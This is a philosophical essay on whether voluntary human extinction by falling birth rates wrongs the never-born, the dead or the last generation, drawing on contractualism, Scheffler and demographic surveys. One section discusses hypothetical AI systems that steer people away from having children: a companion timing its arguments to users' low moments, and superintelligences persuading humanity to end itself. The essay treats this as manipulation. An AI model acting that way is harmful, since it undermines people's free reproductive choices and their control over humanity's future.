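Beard and Kaczmarek try to complete the argument. They think people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. When we decide not to create a woman who would have had a good life, they think we ignore the interests she has in the outcome where she exists and is glad to be alive. They conclude that she has an existential claim on us, meaning a claim to be given a good life by being brought into existence. They accept that this claim may be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway.

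Suppose a good life of 80 years is worth 80 units to the person who lives it, and existential claims count for a tenth as much as ordinary ones. Every possible person who would have such a life then has a claim of strength 8. The table compares that claim with the burden, in the same units, on whoever would have to create the person.

| Possible person | Strength of the claim | Cost of creating the person | Which is greater? |
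|---|---|---|---|
| Child of a couple determined to stay childless | 8 | 15 | The cost |
| Child of a mildly reluctant couple | 8 | 5 | The claim |
| Conscious AI mind that is cheap to run | 8 | 0.01 | The claim |

The mildly reluctant couple would wrong their possible child by staying childless. Once they had that child, a possible second child would have the same claim, and then a third, until the burden of another child exceeded 8. If existential claims counted for a twentieth, the couple would be free to have no children, but if they counted for a fifth, even the determined couple would do wrong by having none. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument gives no basis for choosing the right fraction.

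The discount does even less to limit the number of AI minds. If such minds could be conscious and have good lives, existential claims would have to count for less than one eight-thousandth of ordinary ones before we could decline to create the mind in the table. Otherwise we would have to keep creating such minds until the electricity became too expensive or living people began to suffer. These minds would compete with possible humans for resources, which would often go to the cheaper minds. Existential claims are therefore a poor reason to want humanity in particular to continue.

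So far, the example compares one claim with one cost. If claims add up, the determined couple are in the wrong if their child would have even one child, because two claims of 8 outweigh a cost of 15. Over enough generations, the total would exceed almost any cost, so existential claims would demand far too much. But the contractualists whom Beard and Kaczmarek are addressing usually compare people's claims one at a time. In the thousand-year case, each living person stands to gain 920 units, while each possible person has a claim of 8. The living then have the stronger claims and may bring about the ending that Parfit condemned.

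Finneron-Burns similarly objects that if possible people have claims, every action could be wrong, because whatever we do, someone is never created. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that this depends on how much weight the claims have, and that it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people merely because their claims are hard to add up. This reply is fair, but limited.

Parfit illustrates a problem with the discount using three possible outcomes. In A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In C, Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60. If a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who would exist either way, B is better than A because of Tom's extra 20 years, C is better than B because of Harry's, and A is better than C because of Dick's. The ranking is circular, with each outcome worse than one of the others. Parfit concludes that existential benefits count in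 full when we judge outcomes. Beard and Kaczmarek can avoid the circle by applying their discount only to what we owe people, where Parfit also allows some priority for those who exist. They would then have to accept that we may often owe it to existing people to bring about the worse outcome.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody ever holds an unmet existential claim, because the woman has her good life if we create her and never exists to hold a claim if we don't. Beard and Kaczmarek describe the failure to create her as bad for her and as a kind of harm. They go further than Parfit, who says that never existing could not be bad for anyone. But they claim only that a contractualist could consistently accept existential claims, not that every contractualist must.

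Rejecting the asymmetry is simpler if we don't say that the never-born have claims. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer finds none of the defenses of the asymmetry successful. He thinks we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. His reason is that the happy lives would make the world better in one way, which can be true even if their absence wrongs nobody.

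### What the dead can ask of us

The case that the dead can be wronged is stronger than the case for the never-born, because the dead once existed and had interests. Feinberg admits that a corpse has no more wishes than a rock. But when someone dies after we have promised them something, we still have a duty to keep the promise, and often it falls due only at their death, as with a will or a life insurance policy. Feinberg concludes that some interests survive their owners and remain the basis for claims on us, which other people can press on the dead person's behalf. He concedes that this may be a kind of fiction, but the living have a real interest in maintaining it, since they want others to respect their own wishes after they die.

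This seems hard to reconcile with Feinberg's view that the compact violates no one's rights. Many people have died hoping that their families, or humanity, would carry on. If a man's interest in who gets his house can survive him, his interest in having great-grandchildren presumably can too. The compact would defeat millions of such interests.

One way to reconcile the two is to say that the claims of the dead expire. Feinberg says that surviving interests are "not immortal". He thinks we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell damaging lies about them to their contemporaries, but we can hardly owe Julius Caesar the same protection. On this view, the medieval dead have no claim on the last generation, but that generation's parents and grandparents still would, so expiry removes only part of the conflict.

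A better way to resolve whether non-replacement wrongs the dead is to look at what the claim would require. A man's right to leave his house to his granddaughter does not let him oblige her to get pregnant. He had no right to great-grandchildren while he was alive, however much he wanted them, and his death does not create one.

### Sacrifices for posterity

Some of the dead gave up their health, money or lives so that later people could live better. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong these people, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

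Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is Jeff, who needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael, even though Michael had no duty to help and attached no conditions. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

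The argument doesn't give the never-born any claims. On this argument, the dead have the complaint, and future people matter only because their good lives would make past sacrifices more worthwhile. It does assume that a good life benefits the person who lives it. *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns's reply, criticises this assumption as unsupported, but Parfit's comparison with Sam gives it reasonable support.

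Her objection about trust is more damaging. Suppose you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns says they have not betrayed your trust, because they never agreed to your plan. We never agreed to anything with our ancestors either. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray your trust, but may be justified in doing so. Kaczmarek and Beard define trust as the expectation that people will respond to the moral reasons a sacrifice creates, and people can have that expectation without an agreement.

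This answer saves the claim by making it easy to override. Kaczmarek and Beard say that the claim's strength depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with or without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the duty fits what we would be inclined to do anyway. They add that we cannot be required to give up more than the person who made the original sacrifice, and that the duty should broadly fit our own idea of a good life.

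If a doctor died of an infection while testing a vaccine, and the last generation lives three hundred years later, the vaccine will already have saved people in ten generations. Saving an eleventh would make her sacrifice more worthwhile, but without it her sacrifice is still not wasted as Jeff's liver was. A woman who wants children will probably have them anyway, while one who doesn't could satisfy the dead's claim only by reshaping her life, which Kaczmarek and Beard say the dead may not require. The claim therefore has least force against the people whose choices lead to extinction.

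Since Kaczmarek and Beard think a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, no number of generations would fully satisfy the dead either. If humanity ended in a billion years, the doctor would still have some complaint. Not every sacrifice counts in favour of more births. Someone who went to prison for distributing contraceptives made a sacrifice so that later people could decide for themselves whether to have children.

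### Humanity's unfinished business

If the last runner in a relay race sits down, the race can also be spoiled for the earlier runners. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) uses this comparison to explain why extinction might be bad even if extra happy lives add no value. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame for an exciting story to stop while some of its long endeavours were incomplete.

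Knutzen distinguishes projects that have a goal from activities that people can only continue. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so it can get closer to completion. Art probably has no such goal. Another century of painting may be well worth having, but it would not bring painting closer to completion. On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would stop valuable projects before they reached their goals.

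Only some goals can give us a reason to continue the species. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending out another space probe, but extinction would also end hunger, so the duty to prevent hunger gives us no such reason. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us one. Knutzen also distinguishes the value of such discoveries from their effect on welfare. A future in which people learn how all the physical forces fit together seems more meaningful than one in which they never do, even if they are no happier.

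One worry is that this makes progress valuable for nobody. Knutzen imagines people holding lights in a chain to make a beautiful pattern that is visible only from space, where no one will ever see it. Forming the chain would be pointless. The reply is that science, unlike the chain, serves a genuine value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part.

The relay suggests a debt to earlier runners, but Knutzen is sceptical of duties to the past and does not rely on them. The dead scientists may share in a later success, but they are not wronged if it never comes. This leaves a reason to hope that humanity continues, and perhaps some reason to help, though other considerations can outweigh it. It does not seem strong enough to outweigh a person's reasons for not wanting a child, especially as one more child is unlikely to be the one who completes physics.

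### If AI successors carried on the work

This reason against extinction also holds only while humanity has important business left to finish, as Knutzen accepts. In the standard case, humanity could finish it before the last people die. At a fertility rate of 1.4, the population takes some 900 years to fall to 40,000, whereas relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old. People would also have AI systems to help them throughout.

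If the work were still incomplete, AI successors might finish it. Knutzen writes of human beings carrying the baton, though not necessarily any particular human beings. If the goal is to understand nature, a conscious AI system would seem able to achieve it as well as a person could. The successors would have started from human discoveries and taken up human questions, which makes them more like late-joining teammates than rivals. This is a reply to the objection that the achievement would no longer be humanity's.

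Unconscious successors, by contrast, might fill archives with correct theories that nobody would read or understand, which would be very close to the chain of lights that no one sees.

Whether AI successors would be conscious also matters to Kaczmarek and Beard's argument. They say that what we owe past benefactors depends on the reasons their sacrifices create, not on their wishes. The doctor who tested the vaccine probably never thought about machines, but her sacrifice would have done more good if conscious AI successors had good lives thanks to the civilisation she helped to preserve. Successors that felt nothing could not benefit from it.

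Whether the surviving interests that Feinberg describes are fulfilled depends on what the person wished for. An AI system might fulfill a scholar's wish for someone to finish her dictionary, but successors of that kind, however capable or happy, would not fulfill a man's wish for great-grandchildren. He never had a right to great-grandchildren, though, so his disappointed hope does not show that anyone has wronged him.

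## Could the last generation reasonably object?

The last people alive are better placed to complain than the never-born or the dead, because they exist and have to live through the ending. They may have no right to successors, since nobody is obliged to have children for their sake. But people can have grounds to complain of a heavy burden even when it violates no recognised right, and growing old in an emptying world might be a very heavy one. Contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a way to weigh such a complaint.

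### How contractualists weigh objections

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In the standard case, we start with a principle that permits what people do, such as one that lets anyone stay childless, even if so many others do that humanity dies out. We imagine everyone being free to act on it and look for the person with the strongest objection, who may well belong to the last generation. Then we do the same for the alternatives, such as a principle that everyone who can have a child must have one. If the strongest objection to the permissive principle outweighs the strongest objection to one of the alternatives, it is reasonable to reject the permissive principle, and people who stay childless act wrongly.

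An objection has to concern the objector's own life. She may say that a principle would cause her pain, deny her an opportunity or treat her unfairly, but not merely that it would make the world worse. Beard and Kaczmarek call this the individualist restriction. Her reasons must also be generic, meaning that anyone in her situation would have them. We can therefore consider the last generation's objections without knowing who its members will be, even though they may not be born for many centuries.

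Scanlon compares objections one person at a time. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. It follows that each of the last 150 people has as strong an objection as each of eight billion would in the same situation.

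### Four reasons against extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

Unless Beard and Kaczmarek are right about existential claims, people who are never born have no grounds to object, because they never have to live under a principle. The loss of civilisation is not a ground for objection either, because once everyone has gone, it is not a loss to anyone. If one of the last people is heartbroken that nobody will play Bach again, her heartbreak counts as part of the trauma, but the absence of music after her death does not count.

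This exclusion applies only to what people owe to each other, which is all Scanlon means his theory to cover. He accepts that we can have other reasons, not based on anyone's complaint, to protect things of impersonal value such as a natural wonder. A contractualist can therefore think that the end of civilisation would be a terrible loss while denying that it would wrong anyone.

The last generation could reasonably object to extinction by war or plague because it would cause them pain and early death. They could also object to everyone being killed painlessly in their sleep, since this would still take the rest of their lives from them. Even if nobody died early, as when a laboratory virus makes everyone infertile, they could object to the psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns holds that extinction is permissible if living people voluntarily accept any bad effects it has on their interests.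 If everyone decided against having children and was content with the result, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

The standard case excludes killing and early death, but the last people could live long, comfortable lives and still be desperately unhappy that humanity is ending. Whether they can reasonably object therefore depends largely on how traumatic they find this.

Finneron-Burns has since written a book on contractualism and later generations, *What We Owe to Future People* (2024), and has begun another project on extinction. Western University's page *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns* lists some of the project's questions, including whether there would be anything bad or wrong about causing or allowing extinction, and whether we owe it to our ancestors to preserve the species, a consideration that was not among her original four reasons.

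### Would the last people despair?

The best-known argument that the last generation would object comes from Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures whose title refers to the lives of other people after one's own death. His main example comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in this scenario has to die early, but people lose interest in nearly everything, even sex, which leads the government to set up "national porn shops", and more people kill themselves.

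Scheffler admits that a novelist's guesses have no special authority, but he finds the core of the story plausible. His afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. A cancer researcher may be happy to work towards a cure that will arrive long after her death, but not if nobody will be left to use it. Composers would lose their future listeners, and people who keep up a religious or national tradition would know that it was about to end. Scheffler suspects that reading, music and good food would lose some of their appeal too, though he is less sure of this. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever, and friendship to remain important.

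Samuel Scheffler finds it striking that people calmly accept that everyone now alive will soon be dead. His infertility scenario differs only in that no new people will be born, yet he thinks we would regard it as a catastrophe. He infers that, in this respect, the existence of strangers after our deaths matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler adds caregiver robots that keep the youngest generation comfortable to the end, to test whether people would fear extinction only because they would have nobody to look after them. He cannot believe that, even with the robots, people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

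With the robots, the infertility scenario closely resembles the standard case, except that James's characters cannot have children and people in the standard case can. Some of the despair in the novel is surely the grief of people who wanted a baby. And if approaching extinction made life feel pointless, people who were still fertile would have a strong motive to try to prevent it. That they keep having few children suggests that they don't feel this pointlessness very strongly, but it doesn't prove it. Everyone might long for humanity to continue and still not want to raise a child who would make almost no difference to whether it does.

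Scheffler's critics doubt that the despair would last or make sense. Susan Wolf, whose reply was published with his lectures in *Death and the Afterlife*, agrees that the news would be unsettling at first but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of the book, she thinks people could still find the time and motivation to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Harry Frankfurt, another respondent, points out that people value many things for their own sake. He thinks painting a marvellous picture could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around for long to admire it.

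Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that valuing a thing is different from valuing the work of producing it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink just after his death, before anyone can find it, and doubts that he would spend his days there writing philosophy. Most artists and scholars want an audience, and appreciation is part of what they are trying to achieve. This seems right about many people, but the island is a poor comparison with the standard case, because a painter in the last generation has contemporaries to show her pictures to, possibly for another sixty years.

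Another of Altshuler's arguments counts against despair. He says that knowing we will die does not ruin our projects because we chose them with limited time in mind. Immortals who suddenly became mortal might well find their projects ruined. If people fit their projects to the length of a life, people born several centuries into a decline could presumably fit theirs to the time humanity has left. Altshuler notes that some work, such as saving the African rhino from destruction by humans, would even become more urgent in an infertile world because it would have a clear end in sight. Scheffler doubts that such adaptation would go far. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start, but he offers little evidence beyond finding this plausible.

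The lack of evidence is a general difficulty. Lerner (2015), reviewing *Death and the Afterlife*, notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research, and suspects that many people would turn to religion and hope for a miracle. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both infertility and Scheffler's other scenario, in which an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after one's death.

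It is also unclear how close the end must be before it troubles anyone. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the boy Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will one day fall apart. This is plainly silly, because the end is billions of years away. Lerner asks whether it would be any less silly to worry about an end millions, thousands or even hundreds of years away. Scheffler admits that he has no solution. In a slow decline, dozens of generations could live before the last one, and most of them might be no more troubled than we are by the death of the Sun.

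People alive today have limited grounds for objecting to extinction. Scheffler thinks living people have "reasons of interest" for wanting humanity to continue, and a contractualist can appeal to these reasons because they belong to people who exist. But concern about extinction is probably weak in people who expect humanity to last another thousand years, and strongest in the few who know nobody will come after them.

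Even if Wolf is right that those few should cheer up, they may still have an objection, because unwarranted misery hurts and other people have a reason not to cause it. If Wolf is also right that they *would* cheer up, they could object only to a period of shock. The most reasonable guess is that some of the last people would grieve deeply, particularly those whose work or traditions depended on successors, while many others would get on with their lives.

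### Infertile and contented

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make people infertile and so happy that they did not mind. If everyone took it, humanity would die out without anybody grieving.

If the trauma is only a matter of distress, the drug removes that objection. If everyone took it knowingly and willingly, a contractualist would have no complaint to make on anyone's behalf. Putting it in the water supply would wrong people in the same way the laboratory virus does. Their later happiness would not cancel the complaint, just as a patient's liking his new nose does not excuse a surgeon who operated without asking.

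Even when everyone takes the drug willingly, many of us feel that something has gone wrong. Scheffler's account of distress helps explain why. If the thought of an empty future upsets us, we care primarily about the empty future and only secondarily about being upset. A father worried about his sick daughter wants her to recover, rather than a pill that stops him worrying.

Scheffler also imagines a drug, one that gives people the false belief that humanity will continue. He expects that few of us would consider it a good substitute for a real future, because we would be treating our work as important for no good reason. Glover's drug need not deceive anyone, since people who take it can know that humanity is ending and no longer mind.

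The last generation might still lose something without noticing, if their activities are worth less when nobody comes after them. Scheffler separates this possibility from his conjecture about despair, because people in an infertile world might lose confidence in activities that were in fact as valuable as ever. He doubts that the search for a cancer cure would keep its value, but he is undecided about history and philosophy. Suppose a scientist who has taken Glover's drug cheerfully spends thirty years on a treatment that would take another two centuries to perfect. She has wasted a good part of her career, however much she enjoyed it. But she could have treated living patients instead. She had fewer worthwhile careers to choose from than earlier scientists did, and if she took the drug willingly, she accepted that loss.

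Most of the last generation's objection therefore disappears along with the distress. The unease that remains is mainly about extinction itself, which contractualists do not count as anyone's complaint. However, if someone refuses the drug, having offered it does not answer her objection. A woman who grieves for the future of humanity may not want to stop caring about it, just as the father does not want to stop caring about his daughter.

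### Growing old with nobody younger

The last people could also object to having nobody to do essential work. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) quotes Benatar's description of a world with no younger generation "growing the crops, preserving order, running hospitals and homes for the aged". If births stopped today, everyone alive in fifty years would be at least 50. The youngest nurses and farm workers would be thinking about retirement, and it would be too late for nearly everyone to change their minds and have children.

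In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, so the ideal number of new people is zero. But he grants that the process of extinction may be regrettable and that a very imminent extinction would be worse for us. He says that on some moral views this may justify creating a limited number of new people. In a phased extinction, births would fall over several generations instead of stopping at once, so each generation would have some younger people to support it in old age.

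The number of younger people depends heavily on the rate of decline. The table shows how many there would be for every 100 people aged 60 to 90, assuming that a generation lasts 30 years, fertility has been constant for a long time and everyone lives to 90.

| Fertility | People aged 30 to 60 | People under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (replacement) | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4 | 67 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 11 |
| No births for 60 years | 0 | 0 |

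If fertility stays constant, these proportions do not get worse as the population shrinks. At 1.4 children per woman, there are always two middle-aged people for every three older ones, which would be a strain but not a collapse.

A gentler decline also means more new people. If each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, all future generations together will have twice as many people as the present one. If each is one third the size, they will have half as many. Benatar considers every one of these lives a serious harm to the person who lives it, so he has a reason to prefer the steeper decline, even though most people would find it harder to live through.

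In the standard case, extinction is phased and unplanned, but there is still a last generation, though a much smaller one. When births cease among a few hundred people, they will face what eight billion would face if births stopped now. Someone who adds up suffering will regard this as an enormous improvement, but a contractualist, who compares complaints one at a time, will find the strongest complaint about as strong as before. It may even be stronger, because a few hundred people cannot staff a hospital or keep a power grid running.

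AI systems could remove most of this burden. An old man has little reason to care whether a person or a machine harvested his wheat, and he might prefer a machine that lifted him gently out of bed at any hour to an exhausted nurse. Machine care would also undermine Benatar's case for phasing, because nobody would need to create young people to look after the old.

But the machines would have to serve everyone. Kenton Engel objects in the Quillette article that Benatar treats the final people as a single group, when the poor would run out of doctors, food and clean water long before the rich. This is a serious objection for a contractualist, who cannot justify neglecting one woman by pointing to the comfort of people in a richer country. If a few firms or governments owned the machines and served only those who could pay, she could reasonably reject the arrangement even if the average old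 person lived very well.

Machines are much less able to replace what people get from later generations. Help with the housework will not console someone who longs for a child. In the standard case she is free to have one, but her child may grow up without classmates, and she may never have grandchildren. Machines might also make the loss of purpose worse. Wolf's cure for despair includes helping each other, and the last people would have fewer ways to do that if AI systems did the nursing and farming.

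AI successors, at least if they were conscious, might offer something to a person who wants an audience. Scheffler briefly considers whether nonhuman persons could take humanity's place. He thinks they might give some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts that their existence would seem just as good to us. One reason is that people want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems like a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers. But he was imagining a new species that suddenly appears, while AI successors in the standard case would have lived beside people for generations. The philosopher Derek Shiller has suggested that artificial progeny could keep the last humans company. If such systems were conscious and remembered their human friends fondly, they would not be strangers.

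Metz (2016) argues in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* that the future gives meaning to people's lives because of their attachment to humanity, not because of what they contribute to it. If he is right, AI successors would be a poorer substitute for future humans. Someone who wants to contribute might be satisfied if AI successors used her discoveries, but someone who loves humanity would still lose what she loves, just as a widow with good friends has still lost her husband.

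### An objection to everyone's choices

The victims of the laboratory virus know whom to blame, but in the standard case extinction results from millions of separate decisions, none of which caused it alone. One of the last people might complain to her parents, but they did have a child. The neighbours who had none may have died decades ago. Many of her contemporaries, and perhaps she herself, will also be childless.

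Contractualists can make sense of a complaint from a member of the last generation because she objects to a principle rather than a particular person. She rejects the permission for everyone to stay childless whatever the consequences, and she addresses her objection to everyone who relied on it. Her own childlessness does not disqualify her. A driver stuck in traffic can consistently want a rule that limits cars in the city, even though she is part of the traffic and staying home would not have cleared the road.

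A member of the last generation has a weaker complaint if she chose to be childless knowing that extinction would follow if everyone did the same, because she has enjoyed the freedom she now wants to deny others. Her complaint is stronger if she had three children and watched their friends decide against having any. Even then, she has to show that her burden is heavier than the one a less permissive principle would put on a person who doesn't want a child. If machines meet her material needs, she has to rely on her grief and lost sense of purpose, while the other person would face pregnancy and two decades of unwanted parenthood. Her burden would probably be the lighter one, at least if the principle requires people to have children rather than merely encouraging them.

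She has a much better objection to a principle that would let earlier generations ignore the coming population decline. People can foresee a shrinking population many decades ahead. Building reliable machines for food and care, and making sure that everyone will have access to them, would burden each member of a large earlier generation far less than neglect would burden her, so she could reasonably reject that principle. She could direct her complaint at the governments and firms that make such decisions, and nobody would have to become a parent to satisfy it.

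She might also ask whether her neighbours really chose to be childless. If they wanted children but could not afford a home, they may share her complaint against whoever kept housing too expensive for them.

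## When is a fall in births a free choice?

Extinction by non-replacement wrongs nobody only if people's childlessness is their own choice. A patient consents to an operation if she understands what the surgeon will do, nobody has threatened or misled her, and she could have said no. This comparison is only partly useful, because childlessness often involves no such moment of decision. A woman might put off having a child at 28, have no partner at 34 and learn at 41 that it is too late. She never decided to be childless, but nobody took the decision away from her. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether anyone interfered with her choices along the way than to look for an act of consent.

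### Force and false information

Force is the easiest kind of interference to recognise, as with the laboratory virus or a worldwide ban on births. A government can also coerce people without a total ban, say by fining couples a year's wages for a second child. Offers are harder to judge. A well-paid engineer can easily refuse money to be sterilised. But if officials withhold famine relief from a hungry woman until she agrees to the operation, they are threatening her, because she is entitled to the relief anyway. To tell pressure from a mere offer, we need to know what people are owed.

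Some births also result from force. According to *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) by UNFPA, the UN's agency for sexual and reproductive health, about a tenth of women cannot make their own choices about contraception, and a quarter cannot say no to sex. UNFPA also counts the worldwide fall in teenage births as a success. When women and girls gain control over their lives, they have fewer births they never wanted, so a falling birth rate can be a sign of more freedom.

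Lies undermine a choice without restricting anyone's options. In 2019 the demographer Daniele Vignoli showed 800 couples in Italy and Norway newspaper headlines about the economy, and concluded that uncertain stories about the future affect fertility (Dunne 2023). A couple who put off having a child because of true headlines are responding sensibly to bad news. But a publisher who invented headlines to reduce births would wrong every reader who decided against having a child because of them.

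A news feed could also give readers a false picture of family life using only true stories, if all of them were chosen because they are discouraging. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that AI already selects much of what people see about the right age for parenthood, what children cost and whether the planet has too many people. She thinks researchers still need to find out how this affects the number of children people want and have.

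### A machine that argues against birth

Manipulators influence people by getting around their judgement, often by exploiting loneliness, vanity or tiredness. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but a rough test is whether the influence would still work if its target knew how it worked. A sister who says that small children are exhausting gives a reason, and explaining why she mentioned it would not weaken it. An AI companion that has learned to raise the subject at midnight, when its user is most discouraged, would lose much of its influence if it told the user why it chose that time.

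Torres considers a case where the same difference matters on a much larger scale. A superintelligence convinces everyone that Benatar is right that being born is always a harm, so people stop having children and humanity is gone within about 120 years. If the machine uses only good arguments and people are free to reject them, an equivalence theorist has nothing to object to, because nobody has suffered or died early. If it exploits people's weaknesses instead, the population falls in the same way, but the machine has made the decision for them and wrongs everyone who would otherwise have had a child.

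*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes a machine that is harder to classify. It is an entirely benevolent superintelligence, and people accept that it is better than they are at moral reasoning. It discovers that the lives of conscious creatures contain far more suffering and frustration than the creatures notice, and that our own values, once made consistent, give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that there should be no further generations. It does not want to kill anyone and would try to convince people to end humanity peacefully.

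Metzinger uses the story to make people seriously consider the possibility that a wiser being would favour extinction, and to ask how they would answer it. He does not predict that this will happen, but he expects that most people would refuse and go to war with the machine if it did, because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on existing.

Accusing people of bias puts consent at risk, whether or not the accusation is true, because anyone who regards a refusal as a symptom of bias has an excuse to ignore it. Metzinger's machine may explain existence bias to people and show them the evidence, but it must not remove the bias without their consent, even if they would think more clearly without it.

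Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, suggests that people might accept such a machine's conclusions if it persuaded them "without trickery, only through intellectual arguments" that its reasoning matched what they care about on reflection. He also doubts that there is a single correct way to teach a machine ethics. Its designers have to decide, for example, whether it should infer people's values from what they do or from what they would want if they were better informed. A machine that learned only from behaviour would never conclude that people are biased in favour of existing. An apparent discovery about human values may therefore result from a choice a few engineers made years earlier, and people can't evaluate the machine's advice properly unless they know about that choice.

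Even honest persuasion may not leave people with a free choice when the persuader is vastly more capable than they are. A brilliant barrister can win a case for either side. If a machine that persuaded people to have fewer children could also have persuaded them to have six each, its success is evidence of its skill but little evidence about who should be born. People would be better able to choose freely if they could hear equally capable systems argue the other side, take their time and check the reasoning themselves.

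If a superintelligence advises people not to have children, it should also tell them about the alternatives, as a doctor should before an operation. Metzinger allows that it might be able to alter human brains so that life became clearly worth living, which would remove a main premise of its argument. Most people would want to know about that possibility before deciding.

A mistaken choice is less worrying if people can reverse it. If an argument persuaded people to stop having children, they would have about four decades to find a flaw in it before the youngest women became too old to conceive. A superintelligence that respected their freedom would tell them about this deadline and help them check the argument.

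### Wanting children and not having them

Most people who have fewer children than they would like have not been coerced or deceived. UNFPA surveyed more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and found that two was the ideal number of children in most places. Respondents most often cited problems with money, job security and housing as obstacles. Among those childless at 35 to 39, 79 per cent of the men and 72 per cent of the women wanted to become parents.

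These figures may overstate how much of today's childlessness is unwanted, because people can want a child and want other things more. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, argue that costs and policies at any particular time explain less of the decline than "shifting priorities". Parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work and parenting have changed and people have found more ways to spend their time and money. A man who tells a survey that he can't afford a child may mean that he couldn't feed one, or that he couldn't have one and keep his flat in the city centre.

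Neither explanation covers everyone. Hotchkiss and Partey (2026), in *Declining Birth Rates in the US*, compared American women of different generations at the same age. The desire to have children dropped dramatically only in Gen Z, the youngest generation they studied, while medical difficulty in having children increased in every generation since the baby boomers. Gauthier, Mynarska and Alkoç (2026), in *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults*, found that many Europeans feel torn. They see the attractions of parenthood but often give more weight to their worries. A slightly higher rent may be enough to make someone who feels this way decide against having a child, and it would be misleading to say either that she didn't want one or that the rent prevented her from having one.

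People's circumstances affect how many children they decide to have. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in their working arrangements would affect their plans for children. On average, the women would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the ability to work from home and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. Davis and colleagues also estimate that the lasting rise in home working after the pandemic led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024.

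Women who had to commute may still have chosen freely. Cheaper train tickets would make more people visit the seaside, but those who stay at home at current prices still do so by choice. Pressure is a wrong when someone imposes it unjustly or fails in a duty to remove it. For example, an employer who dismisses pregnant workers wrongs those who stay childless to keep their jobs, whereas a restaurant does no wrong by making childless evenings more enjoyable.

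### The right to found a family

Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives men and women of full age the right "to marry and to found a family", without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion. It also requires that both spouses freely and fully consent to the marriage, and it entitles families to protection by society and the state. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights repeats the right in binding form. In 1990 the UN committee that monitors the covenant interpreted the right as including, in principle, the possibility of having children, and said that family planning policies must not be compulsory or discriminatory.

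The right clearly protects people against forced sterilisation and bans on births, but it does not guarantee anyone a child. About a quarter of UNFPA's respondents aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. They have no complaint against anyone who turned them down, because Article 16 requires both partners to consent to marriage. A couple who are infertile through bad luck also have no complaint against anyone.

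The right also does not entitle anybody to successors. If everyone were free to have children and nobody did, humanity would die out without any violation of Article 16.

The amount of practical help the right requires is less clear, because "protection" could mean anything from a marriage registry to free nurseries. Article 25 is more definite. It gives everyone a right to a standard of living adequate for themselves and their family, including housing and medical care, and it entitles mothers and children to special care and assistance. A woman who stays childless because she lives in a damp room with three strangers has a legitimate complaint about her housing. Her government has wronged her if it could have provided decent housing and didn't, even though it never told her not to have a baby.

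### When institutions no longer need people

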